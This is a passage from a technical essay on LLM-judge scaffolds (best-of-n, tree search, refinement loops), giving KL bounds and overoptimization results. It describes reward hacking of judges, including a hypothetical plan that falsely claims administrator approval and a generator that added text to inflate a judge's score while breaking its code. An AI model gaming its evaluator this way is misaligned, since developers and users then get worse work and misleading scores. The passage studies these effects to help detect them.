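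KL does limit how much selection can change the judge's average error. Wahi shows that the change is at most M·√(KL/2) if the error always stays within a range of width M. For a judge that is never more than 1 point too low or 2 points too high, M is 3, so best-of-four can add at most 1.7 points to the average overestimate. The bound is informative only when KL is below 2 nats, or about 20 drafts, because above that it exceeds M, and the change can never be larger than M anyway.

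### Random error alone never makes more drafts harmful

Landesberg's idealized judge, for which score and true quality are jointly normal, obtains a share of the possible improvement equal to its within-prompt correlation. Take GPT-5's correlation of 0.27, and measure quality in standard deviations from the average draft. The expected quality of the winner is then

0.27 × E[highest of n standard normal draws]

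The expected highest draw is 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.51 for n = 100, which gives gains in quality of 0.28 and 0.68 standard deviations. The gain keeps growing with n, but more and more slowly.

Most of the rise in the score is still noise. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. When both are normal, the winner's expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of its gain in score:

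Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This fraction is the square of the correlation, or about 7% when the correlation is 0.27. So the judge's score is a very poor forecast of the chosen plan's quality, though choosing by it still helps. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. It cannot explain the declines in quality they observed, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

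### Adding a rare exploit

Now suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains an exploit that places it above every ordinary draft in the judge's ranking, while its true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. In the shop's case, it might be a plan which claims that an administrator has already tested and approved it. The program selects such a plan whenever at least one appears among the drafts, so with p = 0.001 the probability is

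P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected quality of the selected plan is

(1 − P) × 0.27 × E[highest of n standard normal draws] − 3P

The following values are arithmetic on these assumed numbers, not measurements from any experiment.

| Drafts (n) | Gain without the exploit | Chance of selecting the exploit | Expected quality with the exploit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 1.6% | 0.42 |
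| 30 | 0.55 | 3.0% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 9.5% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 63% | −1.58 |

Expected quality peaks near n = 30, or about 2.4 nats of optimization, and falls below that of a single random draft at around n = 220. The judge's average score keeps rising throughout.

The position of the peak depends mostly on how rare the exploit is. The peak comes at n = 5 if the exploit appears once in 100 drafts, and at about n = 230 if it appears once in 10,000. A better judge of ordinary drafts makes less difference. Raising the correlation to 0.70, the value Landesberg measured for GPT-5.2, moves the peak only from about 30 to about 60.

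A developer is unlikely to notice the exploit while validating the judge. If people check the judge's scores on 500 drafts, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the exploit. Even if one does, a single draft barely changes the correlation. The usual validation figures are therefore little help in deciding how many drafts the judge can safely choose from.

For a scaffold that draws only four drafts, this exploit reduces the expected gain from 0.28 to 0.26, so using the judge is still worthwhile. The averages matter less if one bad plan can do lasting damage. The agent will run a plan that uses the exploit once in 250 choices on average, compared with once in 1,000 if it always ran its first draft.

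### Ties and extreme errors

The KL derivation assumed that no two drafts tie. When several drafts share the top score, the program picks one of them at random, and that random choice adds no optimization pressure. If the judge's scores only separate padded plans from plain ones, as in the earlier example, best-of-four gives a KL divergence of 0.36 nats instead of 0.64. The effective n is about 2.7, the number of drafts with which a judge without ties would reach the same divergence.

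Ties for the highest score limit the divergence, however many drafts are sampled. If 30% of all drafts receive the highest score, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, which is what eight drafts would give without ties. In Landesberg's main test, nearly every prompt had a tie for first place, so the effective n must have been well below the nominal four.

Ties also weaken the effect of an exploit. If the plan with the exploit only ties for the top score with 30% of ordinary drafts, its chance of winning levels off at about 0.33%, even with 1,000 drafts. A finer scale removes this accidental protection. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges that marked each criterion of a rubric true or false with judges that rated each one from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings but did not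 consistently make the judgments more accurate. A developer who switches to a finer scale may therefore increase the optimization pressure without getting a better judge.

The size of the judge's largest errors also matters. Errors are heavy-tailed when huge overestimates are rare but still much more common than under a normal distribution. With enough drafts, the winner is then almost always a plan the judge hugely overestimated. If these overestimates are unrelated to quality, the gain from selection eventually disappears, and the winner is on average no better than a random draft.

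If the exploited plan in the exploit example is of average quality instead of 3 standard deviations below average, the expected gain peaks at about 0.62 standard deviations near n = 140, then shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. Selection does worse than a random draft only if the plans that the judge overrates most are also worse than average, as a plan with an invented approval probably would be.

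### The possible shapes of the curve

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They present a theorem that, as n grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem concerns only the relationship between score and quality, so it covers prompted judges as well as reward models.

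This allows quality to change in four ways as the number of drafts grows. It may improve steadily, as it does when the judge's errors are normal noise. It may rise and then fall, as with the rare exploit, or decline from the start, as with Wahi's scorer B. Or it may fall first and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. This could happen if the judge overrates padded plans but ranks a few outstanding plans even higher, because a moderate number of drafts would usually include a padded plan but not an outstanding one.

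If the curve can turn only once, a developer with an independent measure of quality can increase n until quality stops improving and know that this n is best. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose the lower-scoring half of the drafts have a quality of 4, the next 49% have 7, the next 0.99% are padded and have 2, and the top 0.01% are outstanding and have 10. The expected quality is 5.5 for one draft, 6.5 for ten, 2.4 for 500 and almost 10 for 100,000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the curve does turn at most once if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for a judge with one dominant flaw, but less so for one with several.

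### When best-of-n is the best available method

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask whether another way of using the drafts and scores could do better than best-of-n. They measure the scorer by ε², its mean squared error over the generator's ordinary drafts, and the method by its regret, which is how far the expected true quality of its output falls short of an ideal policy's.

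Their bound on the regret of best-of-n has two parts. One is the cost of not having drawn a good enough answer, which shrinks as n grows. The other is the cost of trusting the scorer, which grows as

√(n·ε²)

The square root follows from the limit on individual outputs. Selection makes any output at most n times as likely, so the judge's mean squared error among the winners is at most n times that among ordinary drafts. If a judge's typical error is 1 point on a ten-point scale, the typical error on the selected plan is at most 2 points with four drafts. With 100 drafts, the limit is 10 points, which guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow at this rate on some problems.

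Whether best-of-n is optimal depends on how much the ideal policy has to change the generator's probabilities. If no output needs to become more than C times as likely, best-of-n with n somewhat larger than C is about as good as any method can be. If a few outputs need a much larger increase than the average, there may be no suitable n, because the program needs many drafts to find the good answers, but drawing that many also exposes it to the scorer's errors.

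Best-of-n suits tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. If the generator is right a quarter of the time, an ideal policy can return only correct answers by making each one four times as likely. Huang and colleagues expect a less favorable result under finer standards, such as whether every step of a proof is correct. A migration plan resembles such a proof, because a plan can be partly sound and its best versions may be very rare.

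They also describe a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

### Measured curves with trained reward models

Measuring overoptimization takes a great many quality labels, and people are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. The gain in true quality from best-of-n followed

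R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. If a curve of this form peaked at 16 drafts, the gain would disappear at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

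Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimization. A larger generator did not exploit the reward model more. Quality peaked at almost the same KL with generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between score and quality was also similar. This may not be true of current generators, since Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to actively manipulate the reward model and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

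A slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), fitted reinforcement learning best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. That paper measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons, so the curve doesn't show what happens when a program optimizes against GPT-4's verdicts.

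Math problems offer a firmer standard because a program can check the final answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers per question, and OASST, a small reward model from 2023, chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers (5.2 nats). On the harder MATH-500, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy fell most on difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, from 17.3% to 1.7%. With two newer reward models of similar size, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

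A stronger reward model can withstand much larger numbers. Huang and colleagues gave four reward models 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. This corresponds to about 8 nats. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the generator alone:

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU, math and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
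| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only OASST made the answers worse than the generator's own, and only on two of the three tests. The MMLU figures have margins of around 6 percentage points, so the decline on that test is barely distinguishable from zero. The table gives accuracy only at 8,192 answers, so a smaller number might have worked better even for the stronger reward models. Still, the results show that drawing thousands of candidates doesn't always do harm, and that whether it does depends largely on the quality of the scorer.

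### Tests with prompted judges

Few experiments with a prompted judge vary the number of candidates, and those that do use far fewer candidates than the reward-model studies. Zhou's coding test, with up to sixteen candidates, found evaluator exploitation but not overoptimization, since true quality still rose slightly.

Zhang and colleagues tested up to 40 candidates on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a decline. Another language model measured the gain, and that model may share some of the judge's errors. Choosing the best of 40 is also only about 2.7 nats of optimization. In the worked example where an exploit appears once in 1,000 drafts, expected quality at n = 40 is still almost at its peak, so an experiment of this size could easily miss such an exploit.

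In a smaller test, reported in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B proposed critical questions about a text, and Gemma 2 9B selected among them. Generating only four candidates from each of two prompts worked best, with 59.3% of the selected questions rated useful. The spread around that figure was 3.4 points, so this is weak evidence that usefulness peaks at that number of candidates. The judge's choices were useful 3.4 percentage points more often than random ones.

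Candidates in an agent scaffold may be long records of actions instead of short answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested prompted judges on the work of research agents, asking them to pick one verified run from a group that also contained four to seven flawed ones. The judges were less accurate at this than at comparing the verified run with a single flawed one. Some of this drop is unavoidable; if a judge had a 90% chance of ranking the verified run above each flawed one, and its errors were independent, it would rank the verified run above all five flawed runs in a group only 59% of the time. The drop was largest when judges had to compare how the agents had worked, with faults in reasoning, tool use and evidence scattered through long records.

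## Tree search over partial plans and simulated outcomes

Best-of-n works only if at least one complete draft is good. If a plan has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time, only about one draft in 1,000 is entirely right, so choosing among even forty drafts will rarely help. Tree search can avoid this problem by scoring partial plans as the generator writes them.

### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

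*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) tested this idea on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 was both generator and judge.

The scaffold first splits the solution into "thoughts", which the search adds one at a time. Here a thought is one line of arithmetic that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts turn four numbers into one. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates but large enough for a judge to assess.

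Next, the model proposes several possible steps in response to a single prompt. For the puzzle above, these might include 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.

The program uses a second prompt to have the judge assess whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The judge tries a few combinations and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also rule out numbers that are plainly too small, such as 1, 2 and 3. The program samples several answers and converts them into a score. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, but this isn't obvious from their size, so a judge could easily answer "maybe".

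The program then keeps the five highest-scoring states, requests new steps from each, and repeats until only one number is left. This is called breadth-first search because the program evaluates all the candidates at one level before going on to the next.

The test used 100 fairly hard puzzles, and success meant a valid equation equal to 24. The comparison was with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its intermediate steps in one pass:

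| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
| Chain of thought, most common answer among 100 | 9% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% |

Choosing the best of 100 chain-of-thought attempts would achieve 49% with a perfect judge. Tree of Thoughts did better with an imperfect judge because it could reject a bad first step before building on it. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after their first step.

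The search takes many model calls. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) reran the scaffold, which needed 51.7 calls per puzzle and solved about 65% of the puzzles. Adding lessons from earlier puzzles reduced the number of calls to 11.0 per puzzle and raised accuracy to 85.3%.

### What reasoning models do without the scaffold

The 74% result dates from May 2023. Later models of the same general type still depended on the scaffold. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o solved 9% of puzzles with chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to work at length before answering, which includes trying an approach and abandoning it. *Stop Overthinking* (2025) says this reduces the need for search from outside the model.

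The effect also appears in other search puzzles. In *KORGym* (2025), Claude 3.7 scored 0.14 on a sliding-tile puzzle and 0.46 with its thinking mode on. GPT-4o scored 0.04, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.94.

In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra's *A Fragile Number Sense* tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the Game of 24, without a scaffold or code, and found that even these reasoning models struggled to search efficiently. Earlier that year, *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that o1 solved 73% of an easier set of puzzles and 27% of a harder one. On the harder set, o1 often answered that a solvable puzzle had no solution, the same mistake a judge makes when it wrongly answers "impossible".

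There are few published results on this puzzle for the strongest models of 2026, and the puzzle is probably too easy to distinguish between them. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, reached 99.2% with a light scaffold that usually called for only one approach per puzzle, though this was a single run on a different set of puzzles.

Reasoning models differ in how closely their written reasoning resembles a tree search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that o1 backtracked abruptly, much like text generated from a tree search, though the paper does not claim that o1 runs such a search when it answers. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning flowed more smoothly. After a failed attempt, one of the models examined started a different approach instead of branching from an earlier step. When a reasoning model works alone, no program is maximizing a separate judge's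 scores, but external selection can still improve results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that majority voting raised the model's accuracy in mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%, and suggests that tree search might also complement the model.

### Voting on plans for creative writing

*Tree of Thoughts* included a creative writing task, which was to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. The labels "sure" and "impossible" make sense for arithmetic but not for the opening of a story, so the judge compared the candidates and voted for the most promising one. The generator wrote several short plans independently, and the judge voted five times to choose one. The generator then wrote several passages from that plan, and the judge voted again.

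Voting gives the program less information than separate values do. It identifies the best of the current candidates, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to continue or whether an abandoned branch would be better. This hardly matters in a two-stage search that keeps one candidate per stage, but a search that backtracks needs scores it can compare across branches.

GPT-4 gave the resulting passages an average of 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Since GPT-4 had also chosen the passages, some of that gain could be evaluator exploitation. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, human readers preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the rest about equal. The readers were some of the paper's own authors, but the result suggests that at least part of the gain was real.

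### Searching over actions

An agent that clicks buttons or edits a database has to consider what each action will do. In RAP, a scaffold introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), one language model proposes actions and predicts the state that follows each one. The search uses only these predictions, without contact with a real environment. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the same model supplies the reward for each step, which combines a task-specific assessment with the action's likelihood under the model. The likelihood term favors actions the model was already likely to choose, so it works somewhat like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

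RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which decides where to search next from the results of earlier visits. A common selection rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out for language-model agents, picks the action with the highest value of

Q̄(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q̄(s, a) is the average reward so far from taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and the constant c determines how much the search favors less-tried actions. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. Action A has an average of 0.8 from seven tries, and action B has 0.6 from three. A's value is 1.37 and B's is 1.48, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average.

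The program expands the chosen branch, estimates how well it turns out, and includes that estimate in the average for each state leading to it. After perhaps 50 to 200 rounds, it takes the action it has visited most. A low score therefore doesn't permanently eliminate a branch, though it can in breadth-first search. Averaging also reduces the judge's random errors, but not its systematic ones.

LATS, from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), applies the same kind of search to agents that act in an environment. The judge scores a state only after the environment has responded to the action. The program then combines that score with a measure of self-consistency:

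V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the prompted judge's score, SC(s) is the self-consistency score, and λ sets their relative weight. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly on its own and 62% with LATS. Not all of that gain comes from the judge, because the search stops once the task has been completed successfully, a signal that a single attempt doesn't have.

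*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search on more realistic web tasks, using copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. At each state, the program samples 20 responses from the agent and tries the five most common actions. GPT-4o receives the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions, and gives a score of 1 if the agent has succeeded, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it has failed. The program averages 20 of these scores for each state and expands the state with the highest average first. To go back, it resets the site and repeats the actions that led to the earlier state. The search goes at most five actions ahead and expands at most 20 states.

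On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, where a program checks success, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. Llama 3 70B improved from 7.6% to 16.7%. These were 2024 models, so the absolute figures are old, but a further test on 200 of the tasks shows how much the quality of the score matters:

| Score used to guide the search | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
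| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| LLaVA 34B, average of 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging more verdicts from the same judge added 8.5 percentage points, so random error must have been a large part of the problem. The remaining 6.5 points are the difference between the averaged judge and the true success check. The true check gives no credit for partial progress, so a perfect judge of unfinished work might do better.

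Search also beat best-of-n with the same judge. Best-of-n, which chooses among complete runs, leveled off at a success rate of about 30%, while search reached 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0% with 20. The success rate also rose with search depth, from 32.0% when looking one action ahead to 37.0% when looking five ahead.

This kind of search requires an environment the program can reset. The program could try five ways of moving the shop's records on a copy of the database, but it couldn't delete the original to see what happens and then go back. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions with a classifier or explicit rules.

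### Acting on predicted outcomes

Another way to avoid irreversible experiments is to have a model predict an action's outcome and have the judge score that prediction. WebDreamer, introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), does this for websites. On a shopping site, it might compare clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o describes how the page would change after each action, then scores each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several scores for each action, performs the highest-scoring one on the real site, and repeats the process from the resulting page. An agent that chooses actions by scoring imagined outcomes resembles what the researcher Alex Turner calls a grader-optimizer, an agent that aims for a high evaluation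 instead of the thing being evaluated, though the label may not fit.

The judge now scores a description that may itself be wrong. Let s be the state that an action would really produce and ŝ the predicted state. If V is the judge's score and V\* the true value, the total error has two parts:

V(ŝ) − V\*(s) = [V(ŝ) − V\*(ŝ)] + [V\*(ŝ) − V\*(s)]

A score's error has two parts, the error of judgment and the error of prediction. Suppose the shop's agent considers switching off the old database. The model predicts that every record is already in the new one, and the judge gives this outcome a 9, which would be fair if the prediction were true. But 200 records are missing, so the real outcome deserves a 2. The score is 7 points too high because the prediction was wrong, and a better judge given the same description wouldn't fix that.

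If the prediction and judgment errors are independent, their variances add, so typical errors of 2 points and 1.5 points combine to about 2.5. The errors may not be independent when one model both predicts and judges, since it will probably also miss in judging a fact that it left out of the prediction. Choosing the action with the highest score also favors actions with overly optimistic predictions, for the same reason that best-of-n favors overrated plans.

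Even so, WebDreamer outperformed an agent that acted without planning. With GPT-4o, success on 233 VisualWebArena tasks rose from 17.6% to 23.6% (the paper also gives 23.2%). Search in the real sandbox reached 26.2% but took four to five times as long. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites where the program cannot undo its actions, success rose from 26% to 37%. The predicted outcomes were useful despite their errors, since letting the judge score proposed actions without them gave only a small improvement.

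The agent's success depends on the quality of the predictions. When Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, made them, the agent's success rate on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, slightly below that of the agent without planning. Training the same model on 3.1 million examples of how web pages change raised the success rate to 21.9%.

WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank when it predicted two or three. Gu and colleagues found that in longer simulations the model proposed actions that seemed relevant but weren't available on the predicted page. Every simulated outcome then looked somewhat successful, which made the outcomes harder for the judge to distinguish. Looking further ahead did help in Koh's search, where the judge was given real pages at every depth.

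### How pressure accumulates with depth

Suppose a plan has T steps. At each step, the program draws k independent continuations, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest. The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps, each given the steps before it. Since each step is a best-of-k choice, the bound for best-of-n applies to every term:

KL ≤ T · (ln k − (k − 1)/k)

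For k = 5 and T = 10, this gives 8.1 nats. The program writes 50 steps, as much text as five complete plans, but choosing the best of five complete plans gives at most 0.8 nats. Reaching a bound of 8.1 nats that way would take about 8,900 complete plans.

The maximum increase in any one plan's probability grows even faster. Best-of-five can make a plan at most five times as likely, but stepwise selection can multiply its probability by up to 5 at each step, or up to 5¹⁰ over ten steps.

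To see what this could do to a biased judge's choices, suppose each step has a 20% chance of being padded, independently of the others, and the judge always prefers padding:

| Selection | KL, at most | Largest increase in one plan's probability | Average number of padded steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 nats | none | 2.0 |
| Best of five complete plans | 0.8 nats | 5 times | 3.5 |
| Best of five at each of ten steps | 8.1 nats | 9.8 million times | 6.7 |

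The figures would be the same if "padded" meant "correct" and the judge always recognized a correct step. The chance of getting all ten steps correct would rise from about one in ten million to one in 53. Choosing among candidates at each step therefore lets tree search find solutions that the generator almost never writes in one pass, but it also makes the results depend heavily on which steps the judge scores highly.

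If the program keeps several fragments and draws k continuations of each, the limit on the divergence rises to T · ln k, or 16.1 nats in the example. In practice, the divergence may be much smaller, because ties reduce it and many steps have only one sensible continuation.

The bounds do not apply when one prompt proposes all the alternatives, as in the Game of 24. The model generates each item on the list conditioned on the previous ones and tends not to repeat them, so a step that it would almost never generate first may appear on nearly every list. If the generator alone would begin with 13 − 9 in 2% of attempts, but the list always includes it and the judge always picks it, that one choice amounts to ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. Five independent draws would allow at most 0.8 nats. The number of proposals, k, may not be fixed either. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) notes that the model determines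 how many steps to propose in the Tree of Thoughts procedure.

Koh's web agent does use independent draws. It samples 20 actions per step and keeps the five most common, so the bound should be calculated for 20 draws, which gives 2.0 nats. This filter probably offers some protection against rare exploits, because the judge can select only actions that are fairly common among the draws.

### Search with an imperfect scorer

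Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the accuracy of a judge. CodeLlama 13B wrote database queries and short programs for math problems, and the experimenters used the correct results to simulate a judge with a chosen accuracy. Tree search did worse than choosing among complete programs when the judge's accuracy was 80% or less, and began to do better at 90%.

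The requirement is probably so strict because the judge's errors compound over a search. If the judge keeps a good branch 90% of the time at each of ten steps, the branch survives to the end only 35% of the time. At 99%, it survives 90% of the time. A judge of complete plans has to be right only once. The calculation assumes that partial plans are as easy to judge as complete ones, but Chen and colleagues found in a preliminary test that models struggled with partial programs. They therefore had the generator finish each partial program before scoring it, which made tree search 10 to 20 times slower than choosing among complete programs.

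They also tested real prompted judges. On Spider, a set of questions that a program must translate into database queries, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Best complete program | Tree search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, with execution results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Simulated perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

The generator's most likely program was correct 62.3% of the time, so both methods lowered accuracy with the unaided GPT-3.5 judge. Showing the judge the result of running the program helped far more than changing the search method. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge tested, picked the correct program in 76.5% of the Spider pairs and 93.8% of the math pairs. Current models are likely to be more accurate, so the threshold is more useful than these results for deciding whether to search. The threshold may be too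 low, because the simulated judge made its mistakes at random, and a judge that consistently overrated one kind of bad step could do more harm at the same average accuracy.

Koh and colleagues found that tree search with a prompted judge helped, while Chen and colleagues mostly found that it didn't. One likely reason for the difference is that Koh's judge received the actual result of each action, and each score was the average of 20 judgments. Chen's judge often had to predict from the code alone whether a program would work.

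Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared how search and repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently, perform as the budget grows. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final solution. They used 7-billion-parameter generators and scored partial solutions with trained models rather than prompted judges.

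Search was clearly ahead with one final solution but behind in every setting with 32. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, search with one type of scorer went from 7.0 percentage points ahead to 23.9 behind. On the easiest level, it went from 11.6 points ahead to 3.1 behind. Search also had an advantage in computation, because the comparison counted only finished solutions, and search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

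The coverage of both methods improved as the number of solutions grew, but search improved more slowly. It tended to lose because the scorer had removed every branch that could lead to a correct answer. Yu, Li and Wang traced the failures of one scorer and found that 77% to 89% happened this way. In the rest, the generator had not produced a usable branch at some step.

Coverage favors repeated sampling when the scaffold cannot recognize the correct answer among 32. A scaffold that returns one plan must choose a good plan as well as find it. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) is closer to this case because it compares tree search and best-of-n using the same kind of trained scorer. Search used more compute but showed no statistically significant improvement, and the scores became less reliable at later reasoning steps. The test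 used only 23 problems and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Pruned branches and exploited errors

Search can lose a good plan because the judge scores it too low or scores bad plans too high. In the first case, the plan the scaffold returns need not have an inflated score. The second case is evaluator exploitation, and the returned plan looks better than it is.

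The crossword experiment in *Tree of Thoughts* shows that pruning can help even when the judge makes mistakes. The program abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles with pruning and 1 without. It would have solved 7 if it had returned the best board it reached in each puzzle, because in three puzzles the search found the solution but the program returned a different board.

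Chen and colleagues looked at cases where choosing among complete programs succeeded but tree search failed. On Spider, 17 of the 28 failures occurred because the judge scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong fragment had a high score, the search kept expanding it and rarely considered alternatives. In the other 11 failures, the search ended before finding a correct program.

The clearest example of exploiting the judge came from a loop that revised complete programs. CodeLlama added plain-language explanations that shared words with the math problem. These stopped the program from running but raised the judge's score, and accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for the generator's first choice. Adding a check that the code could run raised accuracy to 42.2%.

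Yu, Li and Wang's results probably include both kinds of error. When they increased the number of candidates per step but kept only eight, coverage stopped improving and sometimes fell, although more problems had a good branch available. With more candidates, bad branches have more chances to outscore a good one, even if the good one's score hasn't changed.

Relying less on the exact ranking can save some underrated branches. Yu, Li and Wang selected branches at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive. In their tests, this improved the chance of keeping a good branch by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. More randomness tended to help on harder problems, where the scorer was less reliable. Random selection also gives overrated branches less of an advantage, but it doesn't correct their scores, so the same judge can still favor them if it makes the final choice.

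Koh and colleagues report success rates, and Yu, Li and Wang report coverage, but neither group compares these with the judge's score for the plan the search returns. A developer can make that comparison by increasing the search budget and measuring both the score and the true quality of the returned plans. If the score rises while quality stays flat or falls, the extra search is exploiting the judge's errors. If neither rises, the search is more likely to be discarding good branches or failing to generate them.

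## Revising a draft against a judge's feedback

In a refinement loop, unlike in best-of-n and most tree searches, the generator can write its next draft to answer the judge's complaints.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the loop from one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks for a draft. The second asks the same model for feedback, with examples of comments that point to a particular passage and suggest a particular change. The third asks for a revision, and it contains all the earlier drafts and feedback:

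yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here M is the model, p_refine is the revision prompt, x is the task, and yₜ and fbₜ are the draft and the feedback from round t. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. It normally returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with models from 2022 and 2023. Three of the tasks had an automatic measure of quality, and GPT-4's results on them were:

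| Task | One draft | After refinement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing a text that uses up to 30 given words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program run faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school math | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The gain was largest where mistakes are easy to spot, such as a missing word. Errors in a chain of arithmetic are harder to spot, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the improvement in math rose to more than 5 percentage points.

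Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which the loop failed to improve a program or a math solution. The feedback misidentified the error's location in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the generator mishandled good feedback.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop to agents that attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and what to try next. The program adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt and keeps at most three notes.

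Reflexion often detected failed attempts without a prompted judge. For factual questions, a program compared the answer with the correct one. For simulated household tasks, one version used a simple rule that detected repeated actions and attempts that ran too long. For programming, the scaffold ran tests that the model had written. Most of Reflexion's gains are therefore weak evidence about loops in which a model's opinion is the only feedback.

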